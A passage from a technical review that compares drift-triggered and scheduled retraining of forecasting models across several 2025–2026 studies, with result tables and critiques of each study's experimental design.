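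The cooldown also explains part of the reduction in retraining. The test period lasted about 29 weeks, so a detector that pauses for eight weeks after each alarm could raise at most four alarms, even on a series that changed constantly. The monthly schedule retrained six or seven times. Retraining every two or three months would have avoided about as many retrainings without a detector, but the researchers didn't test such a schedule. Their results show that ING can retrain less often on most series, but not that the alarm dates were better than those of a slower schedule.

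The forecaster was LightGBM, not a neural network. LightGBM adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. It can't predict values beyond those in its training data, so a lasting rise in level can make retraining urgent. A neural forecaster that rescales each look-back window would handle the same rise better.

### Neural forecasters on public data

In *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting*, Kwak, Jung and Park (2026) compared seven policies on eight public data sets with three neural forecasters (the linear DLinear, the transformer-based iTransformer and the convolutional TimesNet). The models predicted 96 steps ahead, and each retraining started from the current weights and used the latest 1,000 steps. For the scheduled policy, they used earlier data to choose a retraining interval of 50, 100 or 200 steps. ADWIN and KSWIN monitored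 the forecast errors. UPF is the rule from *When to retrain a machine learning model*, and PILOT is their own method. The table gives each policy's average rank by MSE, where 1 is best.

| Policy | DLinear | iTransformer | TimesNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 6.33 | 4.35 | 6.17 |
| Tuned schedule | 2.73 | 3.29 | 3.00 |
| ADWIN | 4.13 | 3.21 | 3.71 |
| KSWIN | 3.81 | 5.13 | 3.58 |
| CARA | 4.85 | 4.73 | 4.90 |
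| UPF | 4.15 | 4.92 | 3.73 |
| PILOT | 2.00 | 2.38 | 2.92 |

The schedule had a lower MSE than both detectors and both cost-aware rules, except with iTransformer, where ADWIN did slightly better. Comparing by MSE alone is unfair to CARA, which is designed to save retrainings and retrained less than half as often as the schedule.

PILOT learns when to retrain from an earlier stretch of data on which the forecaster stays unchanged. For each moment in that stretch, it computes how much higher the average error is over the next 48 hours than over the last 48. It then trains a small network to predict this rise from recent errors. After deployment, PILOT retrains the forecaster when the predicted rise is more than one standard deviation above its running average, unless it has retrained in the last 100 hours.

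PILOT had the best average rank with all three forecasters, but its margin over the schedule was small. Across the 24 combinations of data set and network, the schedule's MSE was on average 5.6% lower than with no retraining, and PILOT's was 0.1% lower than the schedule's, with 14% fewer retrainings. PILOT's average includes one case, iTransformer on exchange rates, where its MSE was 12.5% higher than the schedule's. Without that case, PILOT's MSE was on average 0.7% lower than the schedule's.

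PILOT also saved little computing time. On one data set of quarter-hourly transformer readings, TimesNet took 102 seconds for the schedule's 35 retrainings and 49 seconds for PILOT's 18. If an engineer has to check every new model, avoiding 17 checks saves far more time than the 53 seconds of computing.

Kwak and colleagues also measured the share of each policy's retrainings that occurred while the error of a never-retrained model was rising. This share was 48% for the schedule, 52% for ADWIN, 51% for KSWIN and 71% for PILOT. Retraining was therefore hardly better timed with the two standard detectors, ADWIN and KSWIN, than with the schedule.

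To separate the effect of timing from that of frequency, one test compared PILOT with the same number of evenly spaced retrainings, using DLinear. PILOT did better on seven of the eight data sets. However, on ETTh1, another set of transformer readings, the evenly spaced version had a suspiciously high MSE of 0.562 with about 17 retrainings, while the tuned schedule reached 0.451 with 16. Two nearly identical schedules should not differ this much, so something other than the timing probably differed too, and the test is weak evidence that PILOT's timing matters.

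Another experiment shows the limits of using error to time retraining. The researchers gave one version of the trigger the actual future rise in error, which no live system could know. With TimesNet, this version did worse than PILOT on seven of eight data sets, by 2.6% on average. This is probably because errors can rise from noise alone, as in a stormy month.

### When the number of retrainings is limited

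A team that can check only a few models a year can retrain only a few times, and false alarms can use up those retrainings. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) simulated this with a linear classifier that stayed frozen between retrainings. Each artificial stream had 10,000 samples, its underlying rule changed at the midpoint, and every policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times. One policy followed a schedule, one retrained when the recent error rate crossed a threshold, and one retrained on ADWIN alarms. The table gives the average accuracy after the change.

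| Policy | Sudden drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The error threshold did worse than the schedule because it responded to noise. On average, it used between 66% and 77% of its budget before anything had changed. Dasari had set it at 27%, above the usual error rate of 24%, but results varied between random versions of the stream. With a budget of five retrainings, it used all five before the change on two versions and all five after the change on a third. ADWIN retrained too rarely, using only 30% of its budget under gradual drift. Alarms did better than the schedule under recurring drift, where the underlying rule switched every 1,000 samples, but the difference was not statistically significant.

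Dasari also varied how long a new model takes to train and deploy, and blocked further retraining during that time. When this took 520 steps and retraining was scheduled every 500, the program skipped every other retraining. An operator whose models take five weeks to pass review would similarly miss every other monthly retraining. But the same wait raised the error threshold's accuracy from 49% to 72% after a sudden change, because it blocked retraining on many false alarms and left some budget for the real change. The wait acted as a cooldown, which helped here but probably hid real changes at ING.

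The simulation favors the schedule in one respect, since its single change comes at the midpoint and leaves about half of the scheduled retrainings still to come. When Dasari also let the classifier take a small training step on each new sample, no retraining policy beat never retraining by a margin large enough to matter. That result assumes that true labels arrive immediately.

### Timing in 14 buildings

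Derzsi, Stinner and colleagues (2025), in *Performance-based drift detection for active machine learning model adaption*, tested drift alarms on forecasting models for 35 heating and ventilation devices in 14 buildings in Aachen, Germany, including schools and fire stations. The models predicted quantities such as air temperature or valve position over the next 24 hours. They were trained on one full year of data and made forecasts throughout the next. Four detectors monitored the daily errors: ADWIN, DDM, KSWIN and EDDM, a variant of DDM that measures the distance between errors. After an alarm, the program trained a new model from scratch on the data since the previous alarm, using at least 28 days of data, and ignored further alarms for seven days.

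The table shows the change in a tuned neural network's error relative to a copy that was never retrained. A minus sign means a lower error.

| Device | ADWIN | DDM | EDDM | KSWIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 air handling units | −15.6% | −10.1% | +54.5% | −8.8% |
| 12 boilers | +2.1% | +1.5% | +7.1% | +7.1% |
| 6 heat exchangers | −35.3% | −34.5% | −35.6% | −29.9% |

Retraining helped most on devices whose original models had widely varying errors. Boilers were easy to predict from the start, and retraining usually made their forecasts worse. It raised an untuned network's error on boilers by 23% to 37%, depending on the detector.

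Derzsi and colleagues found no direct relation between the number of models trained and the error, except for air handling units. They conclude that when drift is detected matters more than how often a model retrains. On heat exchangers, for instance, KSWIN triggered the most retrainings but helped less than ADWIN or DDM.

The experiment can't fully support that conclusion, because it didn't include a fixed schedule or the same number of retrainings on other dates. The choice of data may matter as much as the timing. Each retraining replaced a model trained on a whole heating season with one that might have been trained on only four weeks. If the boiler's behavior hadn't changed, this discarded useful data, whatever the date.

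Derzsi and colleagues also cite an earlier study of electricity demand in university buildings that did test retraining on a schedule. Retraining every 24 hours gave the best forecasts, and KSWIN came close with less than half as many retrainings.

### Triggered updates on cloud workloads

*AdaptLSTM* (2026) tests much smaller and more frequent updates. Its recurrent network forecasts the processor, memory, disk and network use of 301 Alibaba machines for the next four minutes. A detector compares the average recent error with the average error on earlier validation data. When the recent average is higher, the network takes one training step. Nobody checks the model between steps, so an update requires only computation.

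To simulate sudden drift, the researchers multiplied the data by 1.5 from the middle of a 301-step test.

| Policy | Updates | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.1776 |
| Schedule, every 8 steps | 37 | 0.1684 |
| AdaptLSTM's alarms | 42 | 0.1674 |
| Schedule with about as many updates | 43 | 0.1695 |
| Schedule, every 5 steps | 60 | 0.1670 |
| Update at every step | 300 | 0.1641 |

Retraining on alarms beat the 43-update schedule by 0.0021, about a fifth of its total gain over never updating. But the 37-update schedule also beat the 43-update one, so differences of 0.001 may reflect little more than when the updates happen. Over ten random seeds, the method's average MAE was 0.1680, only 0.0004 lower than that of updating every eight steps.

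The alarms triggered retraining about once every seven steps, so retraining every five steps took 43% more updates to reach nearly the same error. Under the other three kinds of artificial drift (gradual, recurring and mixed), retraining every five steps and retraining every eight steps both did better than retraining on alarms.

The researchers claim that the method achieves this with 20% of the computation needed to update at every step. That figure is the share of machines the method selects at each alarm. But the training step still uses the data of all 301 machines, because they share one network, so the selection saves no computation. When the researchers turned the selection off, the error and the number of updates stayed the same, but the reported figure rose to 100%.

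Measured time gives a better idea of the savings. The alarm-triggered updates took 1.51 seconds in total, 45% less than the 2.74 seconds for updating at every step. The method made only 37 updates in that run instead of 300, but each one took more than four times as long, 41 milliseconds against 9. If a scheduled update also takes 9 milliseconds, the five-step schedule would need about 0.55 seconds, roughly a third of the time the alarm-triggered updates took.

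Many of the alarms also had little to do with the artificial change. The detector fired 42 times on the data with the sudden shift and 35 times on the same machines' unaltered data. Its threshold is the average validation error, which ordinary errors often exceed.

Alarms did better on a second Alibaba data set, which records containers instead of machines. The artificial changes harmed accuracy far more on this data set. After the sudden shift, the MAE was 0.0261 with about 31 triggered updates, compared with 0.0347 for the five-step schedule and 0.1289 without updates. The alarms also beat both schedules under the other three kinds of drift. But on the unaltered container data the detector never raised an alarm, and the MAE stayed at 0.0312, while updating at every step would have lowered it to 0.0139. The researchers describe this as appropriate caution on stable data, but a schedule would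 have kept updating the model, and even gentle updates could cut the error by more than half on this data set.
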